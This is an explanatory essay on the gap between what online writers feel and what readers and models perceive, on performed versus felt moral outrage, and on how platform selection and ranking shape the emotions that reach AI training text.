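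Readers can all agree on what a writer felt and still be wrong. One writer had felt pride at organizing an aunt's funeral service, but all five readers chose sadness. Another had felt anger when her waters broke early during pregnancy, but all five chose fear. A third described a breakup that had caused no particular emotion, and all five again chose sadness. The readers were paying attention and their guesses were sensible, but they shared the same idea of how a funeral or a breakup usually feels, and the texts contained nothing to suggest otherwise.

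Agreement among readers is still some evidence that they are right. Judging by the numbering of Troiano and colleagues' examples, readers were unanimous on 262 texts and right about 210 of them, or 80%, compared with 50% for readers in general. The other 52 unanimous labels were wrong, and a dataset with only readers' labels can't show which ones.

High agreement can also come from the choice of question or annotator. *EmoBank*, which asked about both the writer's emotion and an average reader's, found higher agreement on the reader's. A team that chose its question to maximize agreement would therefore end up further from what the writer felt. In the study by Li and colleagues, the language models were unanimous on 84% of their decisions, compared with 70% for the human annotators, but the models' F1 against the writers' own labels was .40. Models that learn from similar text are likely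 to make similar mistakes.

### How a model can outscore readers and still miss the author

In three of the studies, models matched authors' labels better than human readers did:

| Study | Options | Readers' F1 | Models' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 28 | .28 to .32 | .40 |
| Troiano and colleagues | 13 | .56 | .59 |
| Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues | 88 | .15 | .18 |

The rows can't be compared with each other because they differ in the number of options and in how answers were combined. Within each row, the model agrees with the author more than the readers do, but the agreement is far from complete.

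The last row comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez, 2021), which trained a model on millions of posts from Vent, a social network where people attach an emotion to each of their own posts. The model and human readers then labeled 2,640 other posts. The model matched the writers' labels more closely than the readers did, with an F1 of .181 compared with .151. But it matched the readers' labels even more closely, with an F1 of .246, although it was trained only on writers' labels.

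A simple invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the author's feeling has one part that the text conveys and another that it doesn't. A reader picks up the first part but adds slips of their own, such as a hasty reading or a bad mood. A model that has learned from millions of messages picks up the same part without the slips:

felt = conveyed + private

reader = conveyed + slips

model = conveyed

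Let the parts be independent, with variances of 1 for what the text conveys, 3 for the private part and .5 for the slips. The correlations are then:

- .82 between the model and a reader
- .67 between two readers
- .50 between the model and the author
- .41 between a reader and the author

Three of these pairs also appear in the Vent study, in the same order. The model does better than a reader because it makes no slips. However good it is, it can't get above .50, because the private part of the feeling isn't in the text. Newer models may well score higher than those in these studies, since they can pick up more of what a text conveys, but none can detect Ines's fear in a post that gives no sign of it.

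Models can also outscore readers by learning patterns specific to one dataset. Troiano and colleagues' model scored far higher than the readers on two of the 13 options, "trust" and "no emotion", and about the same on average across the other eleven. Readers seldom chose either of those two options. A reader would naturally assume that a writer describing a breakup felt something, whereas the model had trained on other answers from the same survey and could learn that many writers told such stories under "no emotion". This made it more accurate on the survey but didn't necessarily make it better at recognizing what people feel.

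Both of those models trained on authors' own labels. A model trained on readers' labels also learns the misreadings that readers share. If annotators label proud accounts of organizing a funeral as sad, the model learns to call them sad. Readers' labels can still teach a model how people interpret one another. But the annotators saw only the post, so they could not add anything about the author's feelings that the post didn't already suggest.

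## Is online moral outrage felt or performed?

Moral outrage is anger, often mixed with disgust, at a perceived moral violation. Critics of social media often call the outrage there a performance, but that charge can mean several things. A writer may feel no outrage at all, or may feel some and exaggerate it. A writer may also feel everything the post expresses, but only because likes and shares have trained them to react that way. Or the post may be a plain statement of mild outrage in which readers see fury. An invented example puts numbers on these cases, on a scale from 0 to 10:

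| Case | Felt | Expressed | Readers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage not felt | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Outrage exaggerated | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Outrage trained by social rewards | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Outrage overestimated by readers | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Feeling and expression differ only when the writer fakes or exaggerates, as Ines exaggerated when she added capital letters for Marek's friends to see. Trained outrage is sincere, though it may be a poor guide to how bad the wrong was. If readers overestimate the outrage in a plain post, the text is accurate, and the error enters training data only when someone records the readers' judgement as a label. Readers give the same estimate in each of these cases, so they can't tell from their impressions which one they are looking at.

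### Outrage as a signal

People have a reason to display outrage if it improves their reputation. In 2016, Jillian Jordan and three colleagues developed this idea into a theory of third-party punishment, which means punishing someone for a wrong done to others. *Signaling when no one is watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2019) summarizes the theory. Punishing a wrongdoer takes effort and risks retaliation, so it is puzzling that unaffected people do it. The theory explains their punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness, which others can rely on because untrustworthy people would find it too burdensome to copy.

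The cost differs because the same circumstances often reward both cooperating and discouraging selfishness in others. Someone who expects to work with the same people for years gains from being fair to them, and also gains if unfair managers get into trouble. That second gain offsets part of the cost of speaking up. The signal works when:

net cost to a trustworthy person < value of being trusted < net cost to an untrustworthy person

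Suppose being trusted is worth 5, and criticizing the manager otherwise leaves a trustworthy colleague 3 worse off and an untrustworthy one 8 worse off. Only the trustworthy colleague gains overall by speaking up, so the others can infer that a colleague who criticizes the manager is trustworthy.

The theory also predicts that people will punish less when they have a better way to show they are trustworthy, such as sharing money or another resource. According to Jordan and Rand, the 2016 experiments confirmed this. Punishers were also more trustworthy than non-punishers when punishment was the only signal available. A person who gains a reputation for trustworthiness by expressing outrage may therefore deserve it.

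Social media weakens the signal by reducing the effort and risk of condemning someone. If the burden of an angry post is 1 for a trustworthy person and 2 for an untrustworthy person, both gain by posting it, so the post doesn't help readers tell them apart. Some posts are still risky, as Ines's would be if her manager read it. But the theory gives readers much less reason to trust a one-line condemnation of a stranger than an objection made to a manager's face.

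If outrage is a signal, people should also want others to know it came from them. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. This fits a reputational motive, but people who are certain of their cause may be both angrier and more willing to give their names, and the difference was larger when commenters were intrinsically motivated, meaning they cared about the issue itself.

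### Why outrage can be a signal and still be sincere

Jordan and Rand argue that the reputational benefits of outrage can shape what people feel, even when nobody is watching. In seven anonymous online experiments with 8,440 participants, they measured outrage at another person's selfishness. Participants who had no chance to share with a third party reported more outrage than those who did. Without that chance, punishing the selfish person would have done more for their reputation if anyone had seen it. Four further experiments, with 6,076 participants, found the same pattern when participants could pay to punish the selfish person.

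Jordan and Rand's explanation is that people follow a rule of thumb that their reputation is usually at stake, because checking each time whether anyone is watching takes effort and people who seem calculating about morality make a bad impression. In their example, an office worker misses a collection for a homelessness charity because of a meeting, and on the way home sees a stranger insult a homeless person. The worker may feel angrier than if they had been able to donate, even though no colleague is there to be impressed.

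On this account, reputation helps explain why people have the emotion, but an outraged person may not be thinking about reputation. Similarly, hunger exists because it keeps people alive, but a hungry person may only be thinking about food.

One rival explanation is that people who decline to share then judge selfishness less harshly to avoid being hypocrites, which would reduce outrage only among those who decline. But Jordan and Rand found some evidence that the opportunity to share also reduced outrage among people who were likely to take it. The evidence for their rule-of-thumb explanation is stronger for punishment than for outrage. Less deliberative people, who should rely more on rules of thumb, responded more strongly to sharing opportunities when they decided whether to punish, but not when they reported outrage. Jordan and Rand note that reporting outrage costs nothing, so participants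 had less reason to deliberate about it.

The experiments also can't prove that the outrage was felt. Participants were anonymous, but they may still have wanted to look good to the researchers or to themselves. Six of the seven outrage experiments used a scale that combined feelings with beliefs about the wrongdoer and support for punishment, so part of the effect could come from the last two.

Even if the outrage was sincere, the result complicates the argument about value. The selfish act was the same whether or not participants could share, so the extra outrage did not reflect a worse wrong. *Punitive but Discerning* found, in eight studies with 15,472 Americans, that reputation can lead people to punish when it is unclear whether punishment is deserved, but does not make them less sensitive to moral nuance. People who care about their reputation may therefore overreact in general and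 still react more strongly to worse wrongs.

### Moral grandstanding

The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke call moral talk "moral grandstanding" when a person uses it to gain status. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* (Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues, 2019) compares it with lying. Two people can condemn an injustice in the same words, and only the one who is largely trying to impress others is grandstanding, just as a person who says something false is lying only if they mean to deceive.

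Grandstanders may exaggerate their emotions, join in public shaming or make ever stronger claims to outdo others, but they may also be entirely sincere about the issue. If Ines posted mainly to win admiration from Marek's friends, she was grandstanding, but she could still have been as angry as her post suggested. So even a perfect test for grandstanding would not identify which outrage is unfelt, and nobody can test for grandstanding from the words alone.

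Grubbs and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure moral grandstanding in six studies that began with about 6,800 people in total. They distinguished the desire for prestige, or admiration, from the desire to dominate others, for instance by shaming opponents. People with stronger grandstanding motives had more status-seeking personality traits and more moral and political conflict in their daily lives. The questionnaire measures a general tendency and relies on people to admit it, which some grandstanders probably won't do. It doesn't show how many outraged posts come from grandstanding, or how angry their writers were.

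Status-seeking outrage also occurs offline. The cross-country survey *Social media users experience more political hostility* found that the same status-driven people report being hostile in both online and face-to-face discussions.

Some outrage is hard to classify because people express it on behalf of a group. The psychologist William Brady told Kellogg Insight, in *Feeling outraged?*, that when political identities become prominent, people think more about their group's outrage than about themselves. A party supporter who posts "we are furious" may accurately describe the party's mood while feeling only mildly annoyed.

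### How likes and shares train outrage

Brady has also studied what happens after people post. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) covers 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 US Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the others about a passenger whom United Airlines had removed by force from an overbooked plane.

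The researchers trained a program to detect outrage, using 26,000 tweets that annotators had labelled. It agreed with the annotators 75% of the time. They then tested whether likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets predicted more outraged tweets the next day. Their analysis adjusted for how much the user tweeted, how many followers they had, and how much feedback their other tweets received.

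When feedback for outrage doubled, users expressed 2–3% more outrage in their tweets the next day. The effect is small but could add up over time. It was weaker among users with longer histories on the platform, who may already have learned what their followers liked.

Users in more ideologically extreme networks also expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for the users' own ideology. They may have been copying the people around them, or outraged people may have sought out extreme networks.

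Two experiments with 240 people in total tested whether the tweets people see and the likes they receive affect how often they share outrage. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary network. They then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to repost, and saw how many likes each choice received. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants increasingly chose them. When three quarters of the tweets in the feed had been outraged, the odds were about five to one that a participant's first choice, made before receiving any likes, would be an outraged tweet. The second experiment rewarded whichever style had been common in the feed, and participants in neutral networks learned from the likes to choose neutral tweets.

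However, participants in these experiments reposted other people's words and could earn a bonus for collecting likes, so someone with no feelings about the political topics could have done well. The experiments show that likes affect which outraged text people share, but they don't show whether likes make anyone more outraged.

Brady and colleagues write that their conclusions concern expressions of outrage and that they couldn't measure the emotion directly. They also suggest that social media may separate expression from feeling, so that people keep posting outrage after they have become too tired to feel it. A user's tweets would look the same whether the user had learned to exaggerate their outrage or had learned to feel more of it.

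### Whether other people's reactions change the feeling

There is some evidence that social influence changes feelings as well as words. In *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017) gave 102 students descriptions of six violations, drawn from a larger set that included wearing everyday clothes to a wedding. The students read that most earlier participants had considered some of the acts "extremely bad" and others "not terribly bad".

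Students reported more outrage when they believed that others condemned the act. The experimenter had told them not to conform to the earlier opinions, so simple compliance is less likely, but it remains possible because the outrage was self-reported. The effect was small. Information about other people's opinions explained roughly 2% of the variation in outrage, while whether the violation was mild or more serious explained about 33%. Information about others' opinions had no significant effect on disgust.

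This kind of influence can be reasonable, since a student who learns that most people consider an act very bad may have overlooked something about it. But because of it, a thousand outraged posts can contain much less evidence than a thousand independent judgements. If Ines's colleagues became angrier because they had read her post, their posts partly repeat her reaction to the dismissal.

### Do readers overestimate outrage?

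*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of felt and perceived outrage. The researchers used software to find new tweets about American politics, some outraged and some not, and messaged the writers. Those who agreed to take part reported how outraged and how happy they had felt when writing, as Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* describes. They answered within 15 minutes of posting, so they had much less to remember than the participants in Mult²EMo, who recalled past events.

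Dolan (2023), in *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*, describes three field studies with 333 writers and 650 observers in total. The first used tweets about Donald Trump's popularity and his attorney general, William Barr. The second covered the 2020 presidential election and Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court, and the third was designed to replicate the earlier results. Each observer was recruited for being partisan and judged 30 tweets.

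Observers consistently thought that writers had been more outraged than the writers themselves reported. They did not overestimate happiness. The overestimate could come from the writers, the observers or both:

perceived − felt = (expressed − felt) + (perceived − expressed)

The first bracket is the writer's exaggeration and the second is the reader's bias. In the table of invented cases, exaggerated and overestimated outrage both have a total difference of 7 − 4 = 3, but it comes entirely from the writer in the first case and entirely from the reader in the second. Brady and colleagues measured only the total. They could have separated the two parts by also asking writers how much outrage their tweets expressed, much as Bagdon and colleagues asked authors to label both their feelings and their posts.

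Observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more. This is good evidence that some of the bias comes from observers, because a writer's exaggeration can't explain why two people judge the same tweet differently. Brady suggests that heavy users see many very outraged people and come to expect outrage from everyone. If light users overestimated outrage by, say, one point and heavy users by three, the extra two points would come from the observers, but the one point both groups share could still be writers' exaggeration that both read correctly.

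The result for happiness shows that observers don't inflate every emotion. They may pay particular attention to negative information, but writers may also have more reason to exaggerate outrage than happiness when they post about politics, so the result doesn't settle the matter.

Brady thinks both explanations play a part. In an interview for The Daily Northwestern's *Kellogg Prof. William Brady talks new study about moral outrage on Twitter* (2023), he described broadcasters who promote claims they privately doubt as "one side of the explanation". He also said text lacks the subtlety of face-to-face conversation, which pushes readers towards extreme judgements. He told Dolan that the initial data suggest exaggeration can't fully explain the effect, though the study wasn't designed to separate the two causes.

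The writers' reports of their own anger may also have been too low. Anger can fade within 15 minutes, and some people may not like to admit how furious a political tweet made them. Writers who felt calmer than they sounded may also have been more willing to answer a researcher's message. Any of these would make observers look more biased, or writers more theatrical, than they were.

Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated observations in the three field studies. Duplicates make a result look more certain than it is. If every observation appeared twice, for example, the average would stay the same, but its standard error, which measures the average's uncertainty, would shrink by a factor of about 1.4. An effect that appeared to be 2.5 standard errors from zero, which researchers would normally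 call significant, would really be only about 1.8 standard errors away, too few to count as significant. Carriere removed the duplicates and still reproduced all the reported effects, so the duplicates don't explain them. But he reanalysed the same data rather than recruiting new participants, so the effects could still be exaggerated or biased in other ways.

Observers' mistakes can also affect what people write later. In follow-up experiments, Brady and colleagues showed people artificial feeds of tweets whose outrage observers had overestimated either a lot or a little. People who saw the highly overestimated tweets thought the whole network was more outraged and found further outrage more acceptable there. Goldenberg and Willer point out in *Amplification of emotion on social media* that people tend to conform to the emotions they perceive around them. A reader who overestimates Ines's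 anger may therefore write a more outraged post than they otherwise would, which can become training text.

### Rage bait and payment

Rage bait is content designed to make people angry and so attract attention. Its author may be angry, amused or indifferent. Oxford chose the term as its 2025 word of the year, as Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) mention in *From Detection to Characterization*, a study of Japanese posts on X (formerly Twitter) from October 2022 to June 2023.

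The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to check for rage bait in 20,000 random posts that had received at least moderate attention, usually more than 50 likes or reposts. It classified 4.1% as rage bait. They then trained and tested a detector on 18,558 posts that the model had labelled, half of them as rage bait. The detector flagged 6.4% of 17.4 million reposted posts.

Some of these flags must be wrong, and 6.4% is probably too high. In a test with equal numbers of rage bait and other posts, the detector found 86% of the rage bait. If 4.1% of the 17.4 million posts were rage bait, it would correctly flag about 3.5% of all posts. The other 2.9% would be false alarms, nearly half of everything it flagged. This is only a rough check, because the true share in this larger collection may differ from 4.1%.

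Human judges also found rage bait hard to identify. Two crowdworkers who labelled 200 posts reached a kappa of .57, which is moderate agreement. Both crowdworkers and the model labelled one post as rage bait for which the motive is unclear. It claimed that people who call themselves neither left-wing nor right-wing are almost always right-wing, and its author may have wanted to annoy people or may simply have believed it.

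Replies to rage bait contained more anger, disgust, fear and sadness than replies to other posts. Much of that anger may be real, so a cynical post can add many sincere reactions to the public record, including outrage at wrongs that never happened.

The X account Murray Hill Guy is a recent example. Its owner told Roytburg (2026), in *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters*, that X had paid him just under $80,000. He typically earned between $3,000 and $10,000 a month for two or three hours of work a day. He admitted inventing a dating story and attaching a real woman's photograph to it. He said he stood by "probably 80%" of his posts and that the rest were more provocative. That figure is his own estimate, and a person can agree with an opinion without feeling any outrage.

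From July 2023 to September 7, 2026, X paid creators according to how often people saw their posts. It called that program "misaligned" and replaced it with one that pays for original content and tries to exclude posts that solicit engagement or are potentially harmful. The Japanese posts all date from before the first program began, so they show that rage bait was already common without the payments, but not how much the payments added.

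Facebook also pays for engagement. It paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025 for content of every kind, according to *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026). Some of the clearest examples of unfelt outrage come from what Cinque calls "meme factories" in countries such as Indonesia, India and China. These businesses post on pages that support One Nation, an Australian political party, without really knowing who its leader is. The people who write these posts are very unlikely to feel outrage on the party's behalf.

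Payment alone doesn't show that a creator is insincere. Global Disinformation Index's *Monetising Hate* (2026) estimates that 100 YouTube channels it classifies as publishing hate speech will generate $13.3 million in advertising revenue in 2026. YouTube would keep about $6 million of that, leaving an average of $73,000 per channel. That is a strong incentive to keep publishing, but people who hate a group can earn that money as easily as people who only pretend to.

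### How much outrage is strategic?

A great deal of outrage, including outrage that people feel in private, may be strategic in the broad sense that it tends to benefit whoever expresses it. Being strategic in this sense is little evidence of whether the outrage is sincere. In the narrower sense, a writer is being strategic when they deliberately display more outrage than they feel, and the available evidence only loosely limits estimates of how often this happens.

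Brady and colleagues (2023) found that observers saw more outrage in political tweets than the writers reported feeling. That difference is probably an upper limit on how much the writers exaggerated on average. They could have exaggerated more only if observers underestimated the outrage in the tweets or the writers overstated their feelings to the researchers. The average exaggeration is probably smaller than the difference, since some of the difference seems to come from observers overestimating the outrage.

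Rage bait makes up 4.1% of all popular posts, but this figure doesn't measure how much outrage is fake. Suppose 10 of every 100 popular posts express outrage and 4 are rage bait. Rage bait could then make up anywhere from none of the outraged posts, if it is all smug provocation, to 40% of them, if it is all written in an outraged tone. Rage bait also isn't all fake, because some of its authors mean what they write.

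Most outraged posts by ordinary users probably start from some real anger, which the writer may then exaggerate. Outrage with no feeling behind it is easiest to document among accounts that earn money from attention. Those accounts try to reach as many people as possible, so their share of the outrage people read, copy and answer could be much larger than their share of users posting.

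## How do platforms change which reactions end up in training text?

A collection of posts can misrepresent what people feel even if nobody exaggerates, because some people are much more likely to post than others. Platforms then give some posts far more attention, and AI developers have sometimes used popularity to choose training text.

### Selection without insincerity

Suppose 1,000 people hear about Marek's dismissal. A furious person posts about it with a probability of .5, an annoyed person with a probability of .1 and an indifferent person with a probability of .01. A developer then keeps some of the posts according to their popularity. Angrier posts tend to be more popular, so the probabilities of keeping a furious, an annoyed and an indifferent post are .6, .3 and .1. On average, this gives:

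| Reaction | People | Posts | Posts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furious | 30 (3%) | 15 (37.5%) | 9 (60%) |
| Annoyed | 170 (17%) | 17 (42.5%) | 5.1 (34%) |
| Indifferent | 800 (80%) | 8 (20%) | 0.8 (5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 14.9 |

Everyone who posted wrote exactly what they felt, but fury went from 3% of people to 60% of the text. The general formula for this kind of reweighting is:

share of reaction *i* in the text = *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*w*ⱼ

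Here *p*ᵢ is the share of people with reaction *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the probability that such a person's reaction reaches the final collection. When there are several steps, *w*ᵢ is the product of their probabilities, so it is .5 × .6 = .3 for furious people, .03 for annoyed people and .001 for indifferent people. The denominator sums over all reactions. If people post more than once, *w*ᵢ becomes the average number of texts a person with that reaction contributes.

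Only the ratios between the weights matter. If everyone became half as likely to post, there would be fewer posts, but the same share would be furious. Collecting more data doesn't correct the skew, since a million people with the same habits would also produce text that is 60% furious. Without knowing the weights, a reader can't tell from the text how many people were furious, because nine furious posts could come from 30 furious people who post often or from 600 who rarely do.

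The example assumes that anger makes people more likely to post, which is plausible for public controversies but may be wrong for private life. Bagdon and colleagues, for example, took much less time to find people with joyful posts than people with angry ones. Selection could therefore make posts about public controversies too angry and posts about private life too cheerful.

### Who writes the posts

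People differ greatly in how much they actually post. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a review by Lisa Oswald and colleagues, describes a gap between producing and consuming political content that recurs across periods, platforms and cultures. A small minority of very active users write most of this content, while most users read and post little. According to Iyer (2025) in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, the reviewers think this imbalance misleads both ordinary users and researchers who study public opinion through posts.

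The active minority also differs from everyone else. In a Reddit field experiment summarized by the science news service idw, the most prolific commenters tended to be male and very interested in politics. Paying people got more of them to take part but only moderately reduced the inequality in participation.

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, compared the public's impression of Reddit with data on its accounts. Over 18 months, 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment, meaning one that software predicted at least nine in ten people would find hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. Those accounts wrote 33.3% of all content on the platform, toxic or not, which is about 16 times as much per account as everyone else wrote.

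Someone who comments a lot has more chances to write one severely toxic comment, so the 16-fold difference doesn't mean that toxic people are naturally that much more talkative. If every comment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being severely toxic, a person with 40 comments would have a 4% chance of counting as a toxic account, and a person with 600 comments would have a 45% chance. The 3.1% share of accounts also depends on a strict definition. It rose to 33.1% when Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold from nine in ten people to five in ten.

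But the 1,090 Americans in their three surveys guessed, on average, that 41% of accounts had posted severely toxic comments. They were quite good at recognizing which comments the software would flag. In the first survey, they were also nearly right about how much of Reddit's content came from the toxic accounts, guessing 38%. Their main mistake was to assume that a large amount of content must come from a large number of people. A language model could easily learn the same assumption, because it trains on the comments and often has little information about how many of them one person wrote.

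People also hold back when they think others disagree with them. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit about contentious topics that the communities' rules allowed, and received 439 responses. People who believed they were in the minority said they would stay silent 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as people who believed they were in the majority. They were also less likely to upvote a post that expressed their view, so filtering training text by votes would leave out even more of their views.

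A factor of two is enough to change a community's appearance. On r/politics, a large forum for US political news, 58.6% of the active members whom Zhao and colleagues surveyed were liberal, but 74.4% of the links on the forum went to liberal-leaning sources. If liberal members were twice as likely to share a link and everyone shared only links from their own side, the formula would predict:

(.586 × 2) / (.586 × 2 + .414 × 1) = .74

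The close match may be a coincidence. The survey measured what people said they would do, and members might share links to liberal outlets for other reasons, such as which outlets the forum allows. But the match shows that moderate self-censorship could explain the whole difference, even if no one misstated an opinion.

These studies measured toxicity and political opinions, so they don't show how over- or underrepresented anger, fear and indifference are. Indifference is probably the most underrepresented reaction, since people who don't care about something seldom post about it.

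### What ranking promotes

Most platforms use an algorithm to decide what each user sees first, usually favouring posts it predicts will get clicks, likes, replies and other engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how this changes the emotions in a feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about both sets, in random order.

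For each tweet, users rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author was, and how much of each emotion the tweet made them feel. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations:

effect = (average in ranked feed − average in chronological feed) / standard deviation in chronological feed

| Anger | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived in the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
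| Felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Across all tweets, the algorithm also increased the sadness (+0.22) and anxiety (+0.23) that readers perceived in authors. Readers themselves felt slightly more of all four emotions, including happiness (+0.12). The algorithm therefore seems to favour emotional tweets in general, and angry ones most.

The larger numbers are for perceived anger, since nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets what they had felt. Brady and colleagues found that readers tend to overestimate outrage in political tweets. Subtracting one feed's average from the other's removes this error if it is equally large in both feeds, but not if the algorithm favours the kind of tweet that readers misjudge most. The readers' own anger is closer to a measure of felt emotion, and it rose by roughly half as much.

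In percentages, 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. These figures imply a ratio between the weights:

(.62 / .38) / (.52 / .48) ≈ 1.5

An angry political tweet was thus about one and a half times as likely to reach the ranked feed as one without anger, relative to how common each was in the chronological feed. This preference is much weaker than in the invented example, where a furious post was twice as likely to survive as an annoyed one and six times as likely as an indifferent one. But 52% of the political tweets in the chronological feed were already angry, so much of the anger must have come from earlier stages, such as who chose to post and whom users chose to follow.

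Attention is also a poor guide to what people value. Milli and colleagues asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological feed's (+0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political choices less (−0.18). When the researchers re-ranked each user's tweets by these answers, anger fell and happiness rose.

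This alternative ranking was also biased, because it reduced hostility towards the reader's political side but left hostility towards the other side roughly unchanged. Ranking by what people say they want to see would therefore also select some reactions over others, partly according to which side those reactions favour.

### Effects differ between platforms and outcomes

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a longer experiment a few months later, after Twitter had become X (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

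The algorithm changed whose posts users saw. News organizations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one. The share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%, and the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on either opinions or polarization. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because users keep following the accounts they discovered while the algorithm was on. The two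 groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in other ways.

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. This changed how much political content those users saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Other experiments on Meta's platforms removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and these didn't detectably change attitudes either.

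Other work has found that feed ranking has some effect on feelings towards political opponents. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a 2024 experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. Seeing more of these posts increased dislike of the other party and was associated with more anger and sadness. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, with 9,386 users. On average, the alternatives reduced polarization by only 0.03 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on well-being. They slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X.

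These results are compatible because Milli and colleagues asked how a tweet made people feel right after they read it, whereas the Meta researchers asked about general attitudes weeks or months later. A person can get angry at many posts in one evening and still have the same opinion of the other party months later. For training data, the brief reaction may matter more, since people often write replies while they are still annoyed.

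None of these findings directly shows how ranking changes what people write. Small experiments are poorly suited to measuring this, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge about their own. An experiment can change the feeds of a few thousand participants for some weeks, but the people who write the posts still compete for attention under the platform's usual algorithm. If writers have learned over the years that anger gets attention, their angrier posts will appear in both the ranked and the chronological feed, and comparing the two will miss the effect.

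### From the feed to the crawler

If a million people see Ines's post and nobody sees a calmer one by her colleague, each post is still one page to a crawler. The differences in attention that ranking creates therefore don't pass directly into the training text.

Platforms can still indirectly affect which reactions end up in training text. People write more of what earns a response, as Brady and colleagues found for outrage. In the Reddit field experiment, people who received more upvotes than downvotes were more likely to take part again, so votes may influence who stays as well as what they write. Widely seen posts also collect more replies. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) models the feedback loop in which engagement determines the ranking, which then determines what people engage with. An experiment supported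 the model's prediction that personalized, engagement-based rankings increase the consumption of extreme content.

Popularity has a more direct effect when developers use it to filter training text. A well-known example is WebText, the dataset OpenAI built for its 2019 model GPT-2. OpenAI wanted web pages that people had found worthwhile, so it collected those linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes.

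WebText contained the pages that Reddit users linked to, not the comments beneath the links, so the voters chose among texts that other people had written. The threshold was low enough that a link didn't have to be popular to pass, though it excluded links that users had ignored or disliked. It probably had a weaker effect on anger than the popularity filter in the invented example, although the voters' politics and interests may have mattered more. On r/politics, for instance, links already differed from the membership before anyone applied a threshold.

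Developers still use filters of this kind, but the clearest recent example applies to code, which reveals little about human emotion. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the code used to train the open model OLMo 2 came only from projects with at least two stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like. For ordinary web text, developers now rely mainly on large crawls and on classifiers that evaluate the text itself, so a post's own score probably matters less than it did for WebText.

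### How much training text comes from social media?

The best published numbers come from open datasets. For *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig, Lo and colleagues trained classifiers to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the text, comment sections and discussion forums (counted as one format) 8.3%, user reviews 1.9%, and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. These four formats, in which ordinary people often describe their own experiences and opinions, made up about a third of the total.

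The share of comment sections and forums in a corpus depends heavily on later filtering. Of two widely used quality filters, one reduced that share to 4.4% and the other increased it to 12.4%. A developer's choice of filter can therefore nearly triple the share, even with the same original crawl.

The 8.3% includes comments under news articles and blog posts as well as social media, and it leaves out whatever the crawler couldn't reach. Crawlers that stay out of pages requiring a sign-in will miss much of Facebook, for example, so the evidence about Facebook's ranking may have little bearing on crawled text. A company that owns a platform or licenses its posts doesn't need a crawler, and its training data could contain far more of those posts.

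Even some developers of open models disclose social media's share of the training text only in part. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later model in the same series as OLMo 2, describes the model's main training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens as web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. Reddit appears by name in a later, much smaller mix of 100 billion tokens, where a synthetic dataset called Reddit To Flashcards makes up 5.9%, or about 6 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of the size of the main mix. The flashcards probably preserve more of a discussion's facts than its emotions. The web text in the main mix may contain many more Reddit pages.

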